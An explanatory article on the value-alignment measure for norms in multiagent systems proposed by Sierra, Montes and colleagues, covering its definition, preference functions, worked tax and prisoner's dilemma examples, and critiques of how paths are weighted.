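# Measuring how far a norm promotes a value: the alignment measure of Sierra, Montes and colleagues

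## What the measure is for and how it is built

A multiagent system is a collection of computer programs, sometimes with people among them, that act in a shared environment, each with its own goals. An online marketplace full of trading programs is one example. Whoever runs such a system usually sets rules for it, called norms, and may want them to serve things people care about, called values, such as equality or safety. *Value alignment* (Sierra, Osman and colleagues, 2021), presented at a workshop in 2019, proposed measuring how well a norm serves a value with a number from -1 to 1, called the alignment of the norm with the value. The alignment is positive when the world under the norm tends to move towards states that are better by the standard of the value, and negative when it tends to move towards worse ones.

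### Why a designer would work on the norms

Nobody dictates each move in a system of autonomous agents, but the designer still wants the system as a whole to have certain properties. Human societies handle the same difficulty with norms, and *Normative Multi-Agent Systems* (Andrighetto, Governatori and colleagues, 2013) gives this as the reason for extending them to artificial agents.

"Norm" has two senses in this literature. Boella, van der Torre and Verhagen (2008), in *Introduction to the special issue on normative multiagent systems*, distinguish a top-down view, in which norms are an instrument for regulating a system, from a bottom-up view, in which norms are regularities of behaviour that emerge among the agents without enforcement. They reported that the field was moving towards the bottom-up view. The alignment measure uses the top-down sense. Montes and Sierra (2022), in *Synthesis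 and Properties of Optimally Value-Aligned Normative Systems*, define norms as rules that a designer or central authority issues, and they leave conventions aside.

An imposed norm is called regimented if people cannot break it. For example, a marketplace may deduct its fee from every sale, so that sellers cannot avoid paying. People can break other norms and risk a penalty, as when a tax office audits some returns and fines the evaders it finds. Montes and Sierra treat regimentation as the extreme case of enforcement, in which the probability of detection is 1.

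A designer can also put values into a multiagent system by writing them into each agent's reasoning, so that the agent weighs equality or safety when it picks a plan. Montes and Sierra grant that this makes the agents' choices easy to explain. But it requires complete access to the agents' inner workings, and the host of a platform often did not build the agents that use it. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Guided Synthesis of Parametric Normative Systems*, add that in shared social spaces the participants' intentions are not public knowledge. The host does, however, control the platform's rules.

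This is the practical case for the measure. Montes and Sierra (2021), in *Value-Alignment Equilibrium in Multiagent Systems*, also claim that the measure applies to any kind of agent, because its definition does not refer to how agents make decisions. This holds for the definition, but less so for any number computed with it, because what happens under a norm also depends on what the agents do. Montes and Sierra say this themselves in the 2022 article, where they also expect the best norms to differ from one mix of agents to another. The designer therefore does not need to examine how the agents make decisions, but still has to assume something about how they will behave. The 2019 paper assumes that all transitions are equally likely, which is about the simplest assumption available, and acknowledges that this is false of real systems.

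Serramia and colleagues had developed methods for picking the set of norms that best fits a society's values, but these methods need someone to supply a figure for how much each norm supports each value. Sierra and colleagues designed their measure to calculate that figure from what happens when the norm is in force.

### States, transitions and a taxed salary

Calculating anything from what happens requires a description of the world in which it happens. Sierra and colleagues use a labelled transition system, a standard model in computer science made up of states, actions and transitions. A state is a full description of the system at one moment. An action is something the agents do; when several agents act at once, the action is the combination of all their moves. A transition is one step from a state *s* to a next state *s′*, labelled with the action that caused it.

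In their example, a person has an amount of money *x* in the starting state, and the action is receiving a salary. Without taxes, the transition leads to a state in which the person has *x* + salary. With a 20% income tax, the same action in the same starting state leads to a state in which the person has *x* + 0.8 × salary. If the person starts with 1,000 and the salary is 2,000, they end up with 3,000 without the tax and 2,600 with it.

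The tax changes the state that an action leads to without forbidding any action. This is the sense of "norm" that matters most in the 2019 paper, although its formal definition also covers rules about when an agent may or may not perform an action. Sierra and colleagues call the world that results from applying the norms a normative world. It has its own transitions and may have its own states. For example, a balance of 2,600 after one payday was not possible before the tax.

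We learn little about a tax from one payday, so the measure looks at longer stretches, called paths. A path is a sequence of transitions in which each starts where the last one ended. Two paydays make a path of length 2, which runs from 1,000 to 3,000 to 5,000 without the tax and from 1,000 to 2,600 to 4,200 with it. This example has only one path of each length because its agents have no choices. When agents can choose among actions, the paths branch, and their number grows very quickly with length.

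The example also shows that the result depends on what the designer includes in the state. Here a state records only one person's money, so the tax can only look bad when judged by personal wealth. Its effect on public health cannot be measured, because no state records whether the money paid for a hospital. A designer who wants to know whether a tax serves public health has to include public health in the state before calculating anything.

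### What the definition assumes about values

Sierra and colleagues take their idea of a value from the psychologist Shalom Schwartz, whose theory of basic human values is among the most widely accepted in psychology. Schwartz (2022), in *Understanding values*, lists six features that all values share, and the 2019 paper relies on three of them. Values refer to desirable goals. They transcend specific actions and situations, which for Schwartz separates them from norms. People also use them as standards to judge actions, policies, other people and events.

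The measure relies mainly on the last of these features, that a value is a standard. A standard can be used to judge which of two states of the world is better. Sierra and colleagues give the example of equality between men and women: someone with this value prefers a state in which women and men earn the same to one in which they do not. A computer can then represent the value as a preference between states. But somebody has to specify what the value means in the case at hand. Montes and Sierra point out that "equality" may mean redistributing wealth in tax policy and splitting the chores evenly in a household. They leave the decision to the system's designer.

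A second assumption, which philosophers call consequentialism, is that the worth of a value lies in the outcomes of the actions that accord with it. *Value Engineering for Autonomous Agents* (Montes, Osman and colleagues, 2023) acknowledges that Schwartz's theory does not explicitly choose between judging by outcomes and judging by duties. The paper chooses outcomes, holding that a norm is moral only to the extent that its effects agree with the values of the society's members. According to *Learning the Value Systems of Agents with Preference-based and Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Holgado-Sánchez, Billhardt and colleagues, 2026), consequentialism is by far the most common approach in work on agents that reason about values.

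Because of this assumption, the preference depends only on the states before and after a transition, not on the action in between. Suppose 100 euros pass from one agent to another. The balances afterwards are the same whether it was a gift or a theft, so a preference defined on balances has to treat the two cases alike. Someone who thinks theft is wrong whatever its consequences will find this a poor account of honesty. The designer can formally distinguish the cases by adding "a theft has occurred" to the description of the state, but must then anticipate theft and build in the judgement that it is bad.

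The third assumption is that norms exist to promote desired behaviour and discourage undesired behaviour, and that they do so by changing the consequences of actions through rewards and penalties. Without this assumption, there would be little reason to judge a norm by the states that follow. Sierra and colleagues also fix the setting as an open online system with rules, in which every agent faces the same state of the world and the state changes only through admissible events and actions that comply with the rules. That last condition fits a software platform well, but it fits a country with tax evaders poorly unless the model treats evasion as an action the rules allow.

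### How the number comes about

With these pieces in place, the measure fits on one line. For a norm *n* and a value *v*,

Algn(*n*, *v*) = the average of Prf(*s*, *s′*) over all transitions *s* → *s′* on the paths possible under *n*.

The preference function, Prf, takes the two states of a transition and returns a number from -1 to 1 for how much an agent prefers the later state to the earlier one with respect to *v*. Zero means that the agent is indifferent. Each agent has its own preference function, so alignment also depends on the agent, and two people who understand equality differently can get different numbers for the same tax without either being mistaken. The 2019 definition does not fix the form of the function, and Sierra and colleagues wrote down four candidates for equality alone.

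The calculation first scores single transitions in this way. It then lists the paths that can occur in the normative world and averages the scores of all the transitions on those paths, giving every transition equal weight.

For most worlds, nobody can list every path, so Sierra and colleagues recommend estimating the average by fixing a path length *l* and drawing *m* paths at random. In their experiments they used 20,000 paths of 10 transitions each, or 200,000 scored transitions for each norm.

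In the salary example, suppose an agent who values personal wealth scores every untaxed payday at 0.4 and every taxed payday at 0.3 (the figures are invented). All transitions in a given world then have the same score, so the alignment is 0.4 without the tax and 0.3 with it. The tax has positive alignment with personal wealth, although it makes the agent poorer than it would otherwise have been. This is because the agent's wealth grows in both worlds, and alignment describes how things go while a norm is in force, whether or not the norm is the cause. Relative alignment measures the tax's contribution. Sierra and colleagues define it as the alignment of one norm minus the alignment of another, so for the tax against no tax it is 0.3 - 0.4 = -0.1.

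### A definition that changed along the way

The 2019 workshop paper was posted to arXiv only in October 2021, so its arXiv date is later than that of some work that builds on it. Nieves Montes, also at the Barcelona institute, joined Sierra for the papers that followed. They presented the equilibrium paper at a workshop in 2020, and it appeared in a Springer volume in 2021. In it, they keep the formula but hold the norms fixed and vary the agents' strategies instead, looking for combinations in which no agent could raise its own alignment by switching strategy alone.

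Their next paper, for the AAMAS conference on multiagent systems in May 2021, uses the measure to search for good norms. A program adjusts tax rates, fines and similar parameters in a simulated society of 200 agents to make alignment as high as it can. For this example, Montes and Sierra depart from the 2019 definition by scoring only the final state of each path, and by scoring it for the society as a whole, from the viewpoint of an outside examiner such as a tax authority. They present both as choices made for the example and say that their method would also work with the original definition. The longer article of July 2022, in the *Journal of Artificial Intelligence Research*, makes scoring the final state the definition of alignment and mentions averaging over the states along the path as an alternative that "one may prefer".

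In *Measuring Value Alignment* (December 2023), Barez and Torr, two Oxford researchers outside the Barcelona group, restated the measure in terms of Markov decision processes, the usual mathematical model of step-by-step decisions in machine learning. They credit the 2019 paper, stay close to its definitions and reuse its example of a 20% tax. Their version still averages preference changes, but first within each path and then across paths. They say that nobody has yet tested it empirically.

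"Alignment" and the symbol Algn thus stand for different quantities in different papers. One of Barez and Torr's examples is a car under the norm "always drive slow". The car starts out safe and stays safe, so no transition changes how safe it is, and the norm's alignment with safety is 0. Under the 2022 definition, the same norm would score close to 1 if the designer rates a safe state that high. Readers who come to the measure through recent work will probably meet the later version. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues, for example, describe it in 2026 as a measure of the final outcomes that norms permit.

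## Scoring one transition with a preference function

Values enter the calculation of alignment only through the preference function, which scores single transitions. Sierra and colleagues define it as

Prf: *S* × *S* × *G* × *V* → [-1, 1],

where *S* is the set of states, *G* the set of agents and *V* the set of values. For a given agent and value, Prf(*s*, *s′*) is positive if the agent prefers *s′*, the state after the transition, negative if it prefers *s*, and 0 if it likes both equally. The function covers every pair of states, including pairs that no transition connects.

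Other models of reasoning with values don't use degrees. *Value-based Practical Reasoning* (2022) labels a transition with a plus if it promotes a value and a minus if it demotes it, and leaves transitions that matter to no value unlabelled. A designer can't use such labels to work out whether many small improvements outweigh one large setback. Numbers make this possible, but only if the sizes of the numbers are meaningful. By definition, a larger number only has to mean a stronger preference, but averaging treats two transitions scored at 0.2 as equal to one scored at 0.4 and one at 0, so whoever writes the function has to choose scores for which this is true.

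The sign of the preference is easy to get wrong. Barez and Torr write at one point that a positive number favours the first state, which reverses the 2019 definition. Their driving example keeps the original sign, with a score of -0.2 for going from safe to unsafe and -0.4 for going from unsafe to an accident. With the sign reversed, both steps would count as gains, and a norm of driving fast would be scored as aligned with safety.

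### What a preference is supposed to rest on

Sierra and colleagues hold that an agent's preference between two states must depend on the properties of those states that matter to the value. For equality between men and women, such properties include equal salaries and equal maternity and paternity leave. Whether engineers earn between 40,000 and 50,000 euros is irrelevant. If Φ is the set of relevant properties, then

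Prf(*s*, *s′*) = *h*(P(*s* ⊨ Φ), P(*s′* ⊨ Φ)),

where P(*s* ⊨ Φ) is the degree to which state *s* satisfies the properties and *h* turns the two degrees into a preference.

The 2019 paper leaves both P and *h* to future work. P is the harder one to specify. Sierra and colleagues call it a probability and, in the same sentence, a degree of satisfaction, but these are different things. In any given state, women and men either earn the same or they do not, so the probability of equal pay can only be 1 or 0. A society in which women earn 95% of what men earn would then score no higher than one in which they earn half. A degree of satisfaction could distinguish these societies, but somebody would have to decide how fast it falls as the pay gap widens and how much weight equal pay gets relative to equal leave. Barez and Torr adopted the formula in 2023 and also left both functions unspecified.

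Nardine Osman, who co-wrote the 2019 paper, later returned to P with Mark d'Inverno in *A Computational Framework for Human Values* (2024). That paper splits an abstract value into more and more specific concepts until it reaches properties that a program can check, and it gives example formulas for how far a system's behaviour satisfies a property. It does not compare the states before and after a transition, so it does not supply *h*.

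The papers that compute alignment skip this step. They write Prf down directly, as a formula in whatever quantities the state records.

### Change, level and step payoff

The papers use "preference function" for formulas that work in different ways. Both formulas from 2020, and one of the four that Sierra and colleagues gave for equality in 2019, each fit one of three forms. The other three from 2019 fit none of them. The examples below use the repeated prisoner's dilemma, the game in the 2019 and 2020 experiments. In each round, two players, α and β, choose to cooperate or defect. If both cooperate, each receives 6; if both defect, each receives 3. If only one defects, the defector receives 9 and the other player receives nothing. A state is the pair (*x*, *y*) of totals that α and β have accumulated so far.

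**Change form.** Sierra and colleagues score equality as relative inequality before the transition minus relative inequality after it:

Prf(*s*, *s′*) = |*x* - *y*| / max(*x*, *y*) - |*x′* - *y′*| / max(*x′*, *y′*).

Each fraction is the gap between the players as a share of the richer player's total. It lies between 0 and 1, so the difference between the two fractions lies between -1 and 1. Before the first round both totals are 0 and the formula divides zero by zero, so a program needs a convention for that case. A change form is any preference function written as *f*(*s′*) - *f*(*s*), where the state score *f* measures how well a single state satisfies the value. Here *f* is the negative of relative inequality.

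**Level form.** In their equilibrium paper of 2020, Montes and Sierra score equality with the Gini index, a standard measure of inequality. For two players it equals |*x* - *y*| / (2(*x* + *y*)) and runs from 0, when they have the same, to 1/2, when one of them has everything. Their formula is

Prf(*s*, *s′*) = 1 - 4 · GI(*s′*) = 1 - 2 · |*x′* - *y′*| / (*x′* + *y′*).

The state before the transition does not appear on the right-hand side. A level form is simply *f*(*s′*).

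**Step-payoff form.** For the value of personal gain, the same paper looks only at the player's reward in the round. Rewards of 0, 3, 6 and 9 score -1, -1/3, 1/3 and 1. For a reward *r*, this is

Prf(*s*, *s′*) = 2*r*/9 - 1.

Two transitions are enough to show how far the forms can diverge:

| Transition | Change form, equality | Level form, equality | Step-payoff form, α's gain |
|---|---|---|---|
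| (9, 0) → (12, 3), both defect | 1 - 9/12 = 0.25 | 1 - 18/15 = -0.20 | -1/3 |
| (6, 6) → (15, 6), only α defects | 0 - 9/15 = -0.60 | 1 - 18/21 ≈ 0.14 | 1 |

The two equality formulas give opposite signs for both transitions. When both players defect from (9, 0), α's lead stays at 9 but becomes a smaller share of their combined wealth. The change form is positive because the world has become more equal, and the level form is negative because it is still very unequal. When α alone defects from (6, 6), the change form is negative because the players are no longer equal. The level form is positive whenever the richer player has less than three times as much as the poorer one, and here α has 15 to the other player's 6, which is two and a half times as much.

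The Gini index falls from 0.5 to 0.3 in the first transition and rises from 0 to about 0.21 in the second. A change form built on it would therefore have the same signs as the 2019 formula, so the choice of inequality index is not the cause.

Both equality formulas always give α and β the same score, because swapping the players doesn't change the result. The personal gain formula can put them at opposite ends of the scale. For example, when α defects alone, α scores 1, while β receives nothing and scores -1.

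### Comparing a state with itself

If 0 means that an agent likes two states equally, every state should score 0 against itself. A change form guarantees this, because *f*(*s*) - *f*(*s*) = 0. A level form gives *f*(*s*) instead. For example, under the 2020 equality formula, the state (6, 6) scores 1 against itself, which taken literally means that the agent prefers the state to itself as strongly as the scale allows. The state (9, 0) scores -1 against itself.

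This case never comes up in the game, because every round pays out at least 6 in total and so no state repeats. But the same fault appears between different states that are equally good by the value's standard. If both players cooperate at (6, 6), they move to (12, 12). Both players have equal amounts in each state, so the definition calls for a score of 0, but the level form gives 1. Montes and Sierra restate the meaning of 0 in the same paper.

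They acknowledge that their formula ignores the earlier state. They note that preference functions in general need not, and that one could use the rise or fall of the Gini index instead. They score only the later state because the game starts from perfect equality, at (0, 0), which in their view makes it more helpful to watch the disparity that may arise than to compare consecutive states.

Players who begin perfectly equal cannot become more equal, so if they stay equal for ten rounds, a change form gives them 0 every time, which looks like a poor score for an ideal outcome. The level form gives them 1 every time, which is more useful to a designer who wants to know how equal the players are. But it does not measure whether the transition improved anything, so it is not a preference for *s′* over *s* in the sense of the definition.

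The step-payoff form has a similar problem. A player who receives nothing has as much as before but scores -1, where the definition suggests 0. A player who receives 3 is richer but scores -1/3. This happens because the formula, 2*r*/9 - 1, rescales the change in the player's wealth and then subtracts 1, so a player must receive more than 4.5 in a round to get a positive score. Subtracting 1 does not affect which of two transitions scores higher, but it means that a negative score is not evidence of a loss.

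Montes and Sierra wanted this function to express greed. It depends only on the player's immediate reward, not on how well off the player already is or how the other player fares. They also wanted formulas less sensitive to the particular rewards in the game, so for personal gain they ranked the rewards and spaced the scores evenly. With rewards of 0, 1, 6 and 100, the same rule would again give -1, -1/3, 1/3 and 1. The drawback is that a jump from 6 to 100 raises the score no more than a step from 0 to 1.

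The problem with 0 disappears when the score is no longer presented as a comparison of two states. In their 2022 article, Montes and Sierra drop Prf and define a state score directly, as a function *f* from states to [-1, 1]. A score of -1 means the state strongly opposes the value, 0 that it is neutral and 1 that it strongly promotes it. They keep the bounds so that designers can compare values, and pick -1 and 1 for convenience. *Algorithms for learning value-aligned policies considering admissibility relaxation* (2024) keeps the state score and removes the bounds.

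A designer can still turn such a score into a change form, but has to halve the difference, because two scores between -1 and 1 can differ by as much as 2 and Prf may not exceed 1.

### Going round a cycle

Using both states does not make a preference function consistent. For an agent who cares about its own gain regardless of equality, Sierra and colleagues propose the relative gain

Prf(*s*, *s′*) = (*x′* - *x*) / max(*x′*, *x*).

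This looks sound. A state scores 0 against itself, and reversing a transition reverses the sign. But suppose that the agent's wealth goes from 1 to 2, then to 3, and then back to 1. The three scores add up to

1/2 + 1/3 - 2/3 = 1/6.

The agent ends with the wealth it started with, but the total is positive. If its wealth changes in the reverse order, from 1 to 3 to 2 to 1, the total is -1/6.

This happens because the formula divides each gain or loss by the larger of the two amounts in that step. Climbing from 1 to 3 in two steps scores 5/6, while falling from 3 to 1 in a single step scores only -2/3. A norm under which wealth repeatedly rises gradually and then drops sharply would therefore have positive alignment with personal gain, even though nobody ended up richer.

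Wealth never falls in the prisoner's dilemma, so this cycle cannot occur there, but the inconsistency still affects scores. A player who starts with 6 and receives 3 in each of two rounds scores 3/9 + 3/12 ≈ 0.58. If the same player instead receives 6 and then nothing, the score is 6/12 + 0 = 0.50, even though the player ends with 12 in both cases.

A change form cannot go wrong in this way. Around a cycle of three states, its scores are

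[*f*(*s*₂) - *f*(*s*₁)] + [*f*(*s*₃) - *f*(*s*₂)] + [*f*(*s*₁) - *f*(*s*₃)] = 0,

because each state score enters once with a plus and once with a minus. The same happens on a cycle of any length. (Scores also cancel along paths that do not return to their start, which matters a good deal once one starts averaging.)

Conversely, a preference function that sums to zero around every cycle must be a change form. Let *s*₀ be any reference state and let *f*(*s*) be Prf(*s*₀, *s*). The scores for going from *s*₀ to *s*, then to *s′* and back to *s*₀ must sum to zero. The scores for going from *s*₀ to *s′* and straight back must also sum to zero, so the return from *s′* scores -*f*(*s′*). Hence *f*(*s*) + Prf(*s*, *s′*) - *f*(*s′*) = 0, and Prf(*s*, *s′*) = *f*(*s′*) - *f*(*s*). A designer who insists on consistency can therefore choose only the state score.

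Preferences can still reflect proportional gains if the state score is the logarithm of wealth. If wealth stays between 1 and 3, dividing the logarithm by ln 3 keeps the preferences between -1 and 1. The steps from 1 to 2, from 2 to 3, and from 3 back to 1 then score about 0.63, 0.37 and -1, which add up to 0.

The 2019 definition does not require consistency. One could defend the omission, because some people mind a loss more than they enjoy an equal gain, and a function that describes them accurately will have a negative total over a cycle. But a designer who uses such a function cannot interpret a positive or negative total as net improvement or decline.

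### Who decides what the formula measures

Consistency says nothing about which state score is the right one for a value. The relative gain is one of the four 2019 formulas for equality, meant for someone to whom equality does not matter. Applied to the transition in which α defects alone and the players move from (6, 6) to (15, 6), the four formulas give α these scores:

| Formula | Score |
|---|---|
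| Relative inequality before minus after | -0.60 |
| Equality after, times own relative gain | (1 - 9/15) × 9/15 = 0.24 |
| Half of own relative gain minus half of the other's | 9/30 - 0 = 0.30 |
| Own relative gain | 9/15 = 0.60 |

Only one of them treats the loss of equality as bad. The formula that scores 0.30 contradicts its accompanying description, in which the agent prefers higher personal gain only if equality is not lower. Equality is lower at (15, 6) than at (6, 6), yet the score is positive. So even a designer who has decided what a value means can write a formula that doesn't match that meaning.

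Montes and Sierra call their formulas "proxies" in the 2021 paper on tax norms, and in the 2022 article they defend leaving the choice of proxy to the designer. They distinguish an abstract value from the concrete goal that gives it meaning in a particular context, and from the purpose that values serve in human life. In Schwartz's theory, that purpose is to meet the needs of individuals and groups and to coordinate their dealings with each other. Montes and Sierra model the goal because one can check empirically whether a goal is fulfilled, which is not true of an abstract value. The purpose is a poor candidate for modelling because concerns about evolutionary survival hardly apply to software. Modelling the goal also gives the designer complete control over what the value means, since the agents do not work out its meaning for themselves.

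This is a good argument for knowing what the system is optimising, but it does not show that the designer's formula captures the value. Their tax model, for example, scores fairness by the share of tax evaders who end up in the poorest fifth of society, so an evader in the richest fifth counts the same as one in the second-poorest fifth. Under the norms that were best for equality, some evaders finished much richer than the average honest taxpayer. Montes and Sierra could see this in a plot of the final wealth distribution, and they remark in the 2021 paper that it clearly goes against our sense of a fair tax code, although the formula does not capture it. In the 2022 article they advise designers to examine the results, revise the formula if necessary and run the search again.

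This kind of inspection is harder when the people who hold the value don't write the formula. Osman and d'Inverno describe uHelp, an app through which people find help with everyday tasks. A community of single mothers understood fairness as balanced give and take, where nobody keeps asking for help without offering any. A community supporting older people rejected this definition because many of its members need help and cannot volunteer. It understood fairness as dividing the work evenly among the volunteers. In Osman and d'Inverno's framework, the communities discuss and agree on the concepts, and engineers define the properties that a program checks.

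The paper's own example goes wrong at that point. Its formula for balanced give and take uses the ratio of a person's requests to their offers, and counts the property as satisfied when the ratio is greater than 1, with higher ratios satisfying it more. This is backwards. If the highest ratio on the scale is 5, someone who asks for help four times for every offer scores 0.75, and someone who offers four times for every request scores -0.75. The single mothers could therefore agree fully on the wording of the concept and still get an app that rewards the members they were worried about.

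An alternative is to learn the formula from people's judgements. Holgado-Sánchez and colleagues argue that specifications of values are notoriously hard to write by hand and may misstate what people mean. Their method fits a function to experts' comparisons of pairs of action sequences, made with respect to one value at a time. The function scores a state together with the action taken in it, so it could in principle distinguish a gift from a theft, which a preference defined on balances alone cannot. But somebody still has to supply the list of values and find the experts, and the method assumes that everyone understands each value in roughly the same way. The two uHelp communities did not, so a designer would have to decide whose comparisons to learn from, or learn a separate function for each community.

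## From a norm to the paths it permits

A preference function can score any pair of states, but only the transitions on paths in the normative world count towards a norm's alignment. The norm, the starting point and the agents' behaviour all help to determine those paths, and the papers make different assumptions about all three.

### What a norm does to the transitions

Sierra and colleagues allow a normative world to have "possibly new transitions and states", and Barez and Torr keep that wording. In their 2020 paper and 2022 article, however, Montes and Sierra define the transitions of the normative world as a subset of the original ones, so a norm can only remove transitions.

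A ban fits either version. If a norm forbids defection in the repeated prisoner's dilemma, it removes three of the four transitions from each state and leaves only mutual cooperation. In the salary example, however, a tax replaces the transition from 1,000 to 3,000 with one from 1,000 to 2,600, which removing transitions alone cannot do. The same is true of the taxes that Sierra and colleagues impose on the prisoner's dilemma. One takes 5 from a gain of 9, so a player who defects alone in the first round moves the game from (0, 0) to (4, 0). Without taxes every total is a multiple of 3, so no path from (0, 0) reaches that state.

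The 2020 paper applies no norms to its game. Montes and Sierra name taxes, fines and bans as possible additions, but taxes and fines that change the payoffs would not fit their definition.

The 2022 article gets around this by letting agents in its model of a taxed society exchange money as they see fit when there is no regulation. So the unregulated world already contains the step in which everyone hands over exactly the tax they would owe, and the tax removes the other steps. This works for redistribution, but the pooled taxes in the model also grow by 5% before the agents get them back, and no exchange among agents can raise the total. The unregulated world would therefore also need steps in which money arrives from outside.

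Enlarging the original world to contain every conceivable step makes every norm a restriction. But then anything may happen in a world without norms, which is not what people mean by a world without taxes. To find out what a tax contributes, a designer needs to compare it with a world in which people keep their salaries. Montes and Sierra use a comparison of this kind in their 2021 paper on tax norms. Their baseline sets the tax rates, the fine and the probability of detection to zero, so nobody's wealth changes. This baseline is one particular setting of the norms, not the world of free exchange. The 2019 account is simpler for taxes because it lets a norm change what an action leads to.

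A single norm may also not fully determine the next state. A tax rate, for example, fixes how much people pay but not who receives the money. Montes and Sierra (2022) point out that several norms are generally needed to determine a transition. They define alignment for a whole normative system, whereas the 2019 formula defines it for one norm applied alone.

### Where paths start and whether agents obey

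Under the 2019 definition, a path can start in any state, and for some preference functions the starting state changes the result a great deal. With the relative gain formula, the same taxed payday of 1,600 scores 1,600/2,600 ≈ 0.62 for someone who starts with 1,000 and 1,600/100,000 ≈ 0.02 for someone who starts with 98,400.

If the starting state is left open, paths can also begin in situations that the norm would have prevented. In Barez and Torr's driving example, the step from unsafe to an accident has a negative score. Suppose a norm keeps all safe cars safe but does nothing for cars that are already unsafe. If all paths start in the safe state, the alignment is 0. If some start in the unsafe state, the step to the accident counts too and the alignment is negative, even though no car that starts safe takes that step.

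Montes and Sierra start the 2020 game at (0, 0), and in 2022 they include a fixed initial state in the definition of a path. This solves the problem for a system with a known initial state. In their tax example, the initial state is partly random, because each agent starts with a random amount of wealth between 0 and 100.

The papers are less clear about whether agents obey the norms. The 2019 paper assumes they do, since only compliant actions can change the state. In 2021, Montes and Sierra describe norms as directives that agents may "adhere to or dismiss", but they leave out any reasoning an agent would use to choose. In their simulated society, 10 of the 200 agents try to evade the tax at every step and the other 190 always pay. The 2022 article says this example assumes regimented norms. That does not fit the tax, because regimentation means certain detection, and in the model the probability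 of catching an evader cannot exceed 1/2.

Because the evaders never change their minds, a higher fine takes more money from those who are caught but deters nobody. Real tax authorities impose fines in large part to deter evasion, but the alignment of a fine in this model doesn't include that effect. Montes and Sierra fixed the behaviour to keep the example simple, and say that their method can also handle agents who reason about whether to obey.

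A designer who adds such agents needs to explain why they would obey, and fear of punishment is only part of the explanation. *Guiding Sociotechnical Systems toward Value-Norm Equilibrium* (2026) treats norms as extrinsic motivators and values as intrinsic ones, so an agent who cares about fairness might pay even if nobody checks.

Breakable norms are also a problem for the idea that a norm acts by removing transitions. Suppose a city introduces a speed limit without enforcing it, and 95% of drivers obey. Speeding is still possible, so the set of possible paths hasn't changed. An average that weights those paths equally therefore stays the same, even though the streets are much safer. To reflect the change, the calculation has to include how often drivers take each path.

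A norm's measured alignment with a value depends on how agents choose their actions. Montes and Sierra's 2020 notation for alignment includes the agents' strategies but omits the norms, and their 2022 notation does the reverse. Complete notation would include the norms, the strategies and the initial state, since a change in any of them can change the measured alignment.

### Equally likely paths and random actions

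Sierra and colleagues note that their assumption of equally likely transitions is false in practice, because norms can make some states easier to reach than others and agents do not choose among their actions with equal probability. They suggest giving less weight to improbable paths or transitions when the probabilities are known. The 2022 definition already weights each path by its probability, because it takes an expected value over random paths.

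"Equally likely" can mean several things. Suppose an agent first chooses between two actions, one leading to a state with a single possible successor and the other to a state with nine. There are then ten paths of length 2, nine of them through the second state. The second branch has a weight of 9/10 if every path counts equally, but 1/2 if the agent picks each available action with equal probability.

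The difference can reverse the sign of the alignment. Let every transition on the first branch score 0.8 and every transition on the second score -0.2:

| Rule | Weight of the second branch | Alignment |
|---|---|---|
| Every path counts equally | 9/10 | -0.10 |
| The agent chooses at random at each step | 1/2 | 0.30 |
| Every transition in the world counts once | 10/12 | -0.03 |

Each of the three rules fits some part of the 2019 paper. The first fits its formula, which sums over paths and so counts the opening step of the second branch nine times. The second fits its experiments, in which the agents choose their actions at random. The third is the most literal reading of its statement that all transitions in a world have the same weight.

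In the prisoner's dilemma, the first two rules give the same result because every state has the same number of transitions. If that number is *k*, there are *k*^*l* paths of length *l* from the initial state, and random choice gives each a probability of 1/*k*^*l*. The taxes in the 2019 paper don't affect this, because they change the payoffs but not the available options.

Path counting and random play no longer give the same weights when a norm restricts agents only in some states. Suppose that whichever player is ahead must cooperate. In the first round nobody is ahead, so all four outcomes are possible. Four transitions are possible after an equal outcome, but only two after an unequal one. This makes 4 + 4 + 2 + 2 = 12 paths of length 2, and 4 of them begin with an unequal round. Counting paths equally therefore gives unequal first rounds a weight of 1/3, while under random play they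 happen half the time. Path counting makes the first round look more equal than it is, even though the norm doesn't restrict anyone in that round. In general, path counting reduces the weight of a bad state whenever a norm limits what agents can do afterwards, even if agents reach that state as often as before.

Random choice isn't neutral either, because it depends on how the designer lists the actions. If "defect" appears as two separate actions with the same payoff, a player who chooses at random defects two times in three instead of one in two. How a program stores transitions can also matter. Under the 2019 tax that takes 5 from a gain of 9, mutual cooperation and mutual defection both add 3 to each player's total. The formal definition labels transitions with actions, so it counts these as two transitions and gives equal outcomes a weight of 1/2. A program that stored only the states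 before and after would merge them and give equal outcomes a weight of 1/3.

So every way of weighting paths assumes something about how agents behave. The later papers simulate agents with stated decision rules, which at least makes the assumption explicit.

### Norms that leave no path

A set of norms can forbid every action available in the initial state. There are then no paths, so the 2019 formula divides zero by zero and the expected value in the 2022 definition is undefined. Sileno and Zurek (2026), in *Norms, Values, and other Ethical Constructs*, treat a state with no acceptable action as an unresolved conflict between norms. Since doing nothing is also a decision, they require a procedure for overriding one of the norms so that at least one action becomes acceptable. The alignment measure has no such procedure, so the designer has to resolve the conflict before computing the alignment.

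Dead ends further along a path are more dangerous because the calculation still returns a number. Suppose a traffic model has no transitions out of an accident, and the designer samples paths of exactly 10 transitions. A trip that ends in an accident after three transitions is too short to count, so the sample contains only trips without early accidents. A norm that causes many early accidents can therefore look harmless. The usual fix is to add a transition from the accident state to itself, which lets the path continue to its full length.

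### Effects or prescriptions

Alignment depends only on the paths and their probabilities, so two norms that lead to the same paths with the same probabilities have the same alignment with every value, whatever they prescribe. In the simulated tax society no agent can steal, so a rule that permits theft and a rule that forbids it would have the same alignment with fairness. Montes and Sierra (2021) call such a rule null with respect to a value, meaning that adding it to the other norms never changes their alignment with that value.

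Consequentialists can accept this, since a ban on theft does no good where theft cannot happen. But people often care about what a rule says as well as what it brings about, and many would object to a law that permitted theft even if nobody ever stole. Consequentialists should also share a practical worry, which is that every simulation leaves things out. If a designer omitted theft because it seemed unlikely, the measure would not flag a rule that allows it.

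The main alternative scores the prescription directly. In *Moral Values in Norm Decision Making*, Serramia, Lopez-Sanchez and colleagues (2018) describe a norm as an obligation, permission or prohibition that applies to certain agents and a certain action. Someone supplies a number between -1 and 1 for how far each norm supports each value. In their example of an airport border, letting all passengers cross freely gets 1 for free movement and -1 for safety, and making passengers register their passports gets the reverse. A program then searches for the best combination of compatible norms, weighting the values by society's preferences.

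Sierra and colleagues objected in 2019 that this approach takes the support numbers as given. Montes and Sierra repeated the objection in 2022, writing that the approach encodes the support for values "without further justification". They also called it implicitly deontological, meaning that it judges norms by something other than their outcomes.

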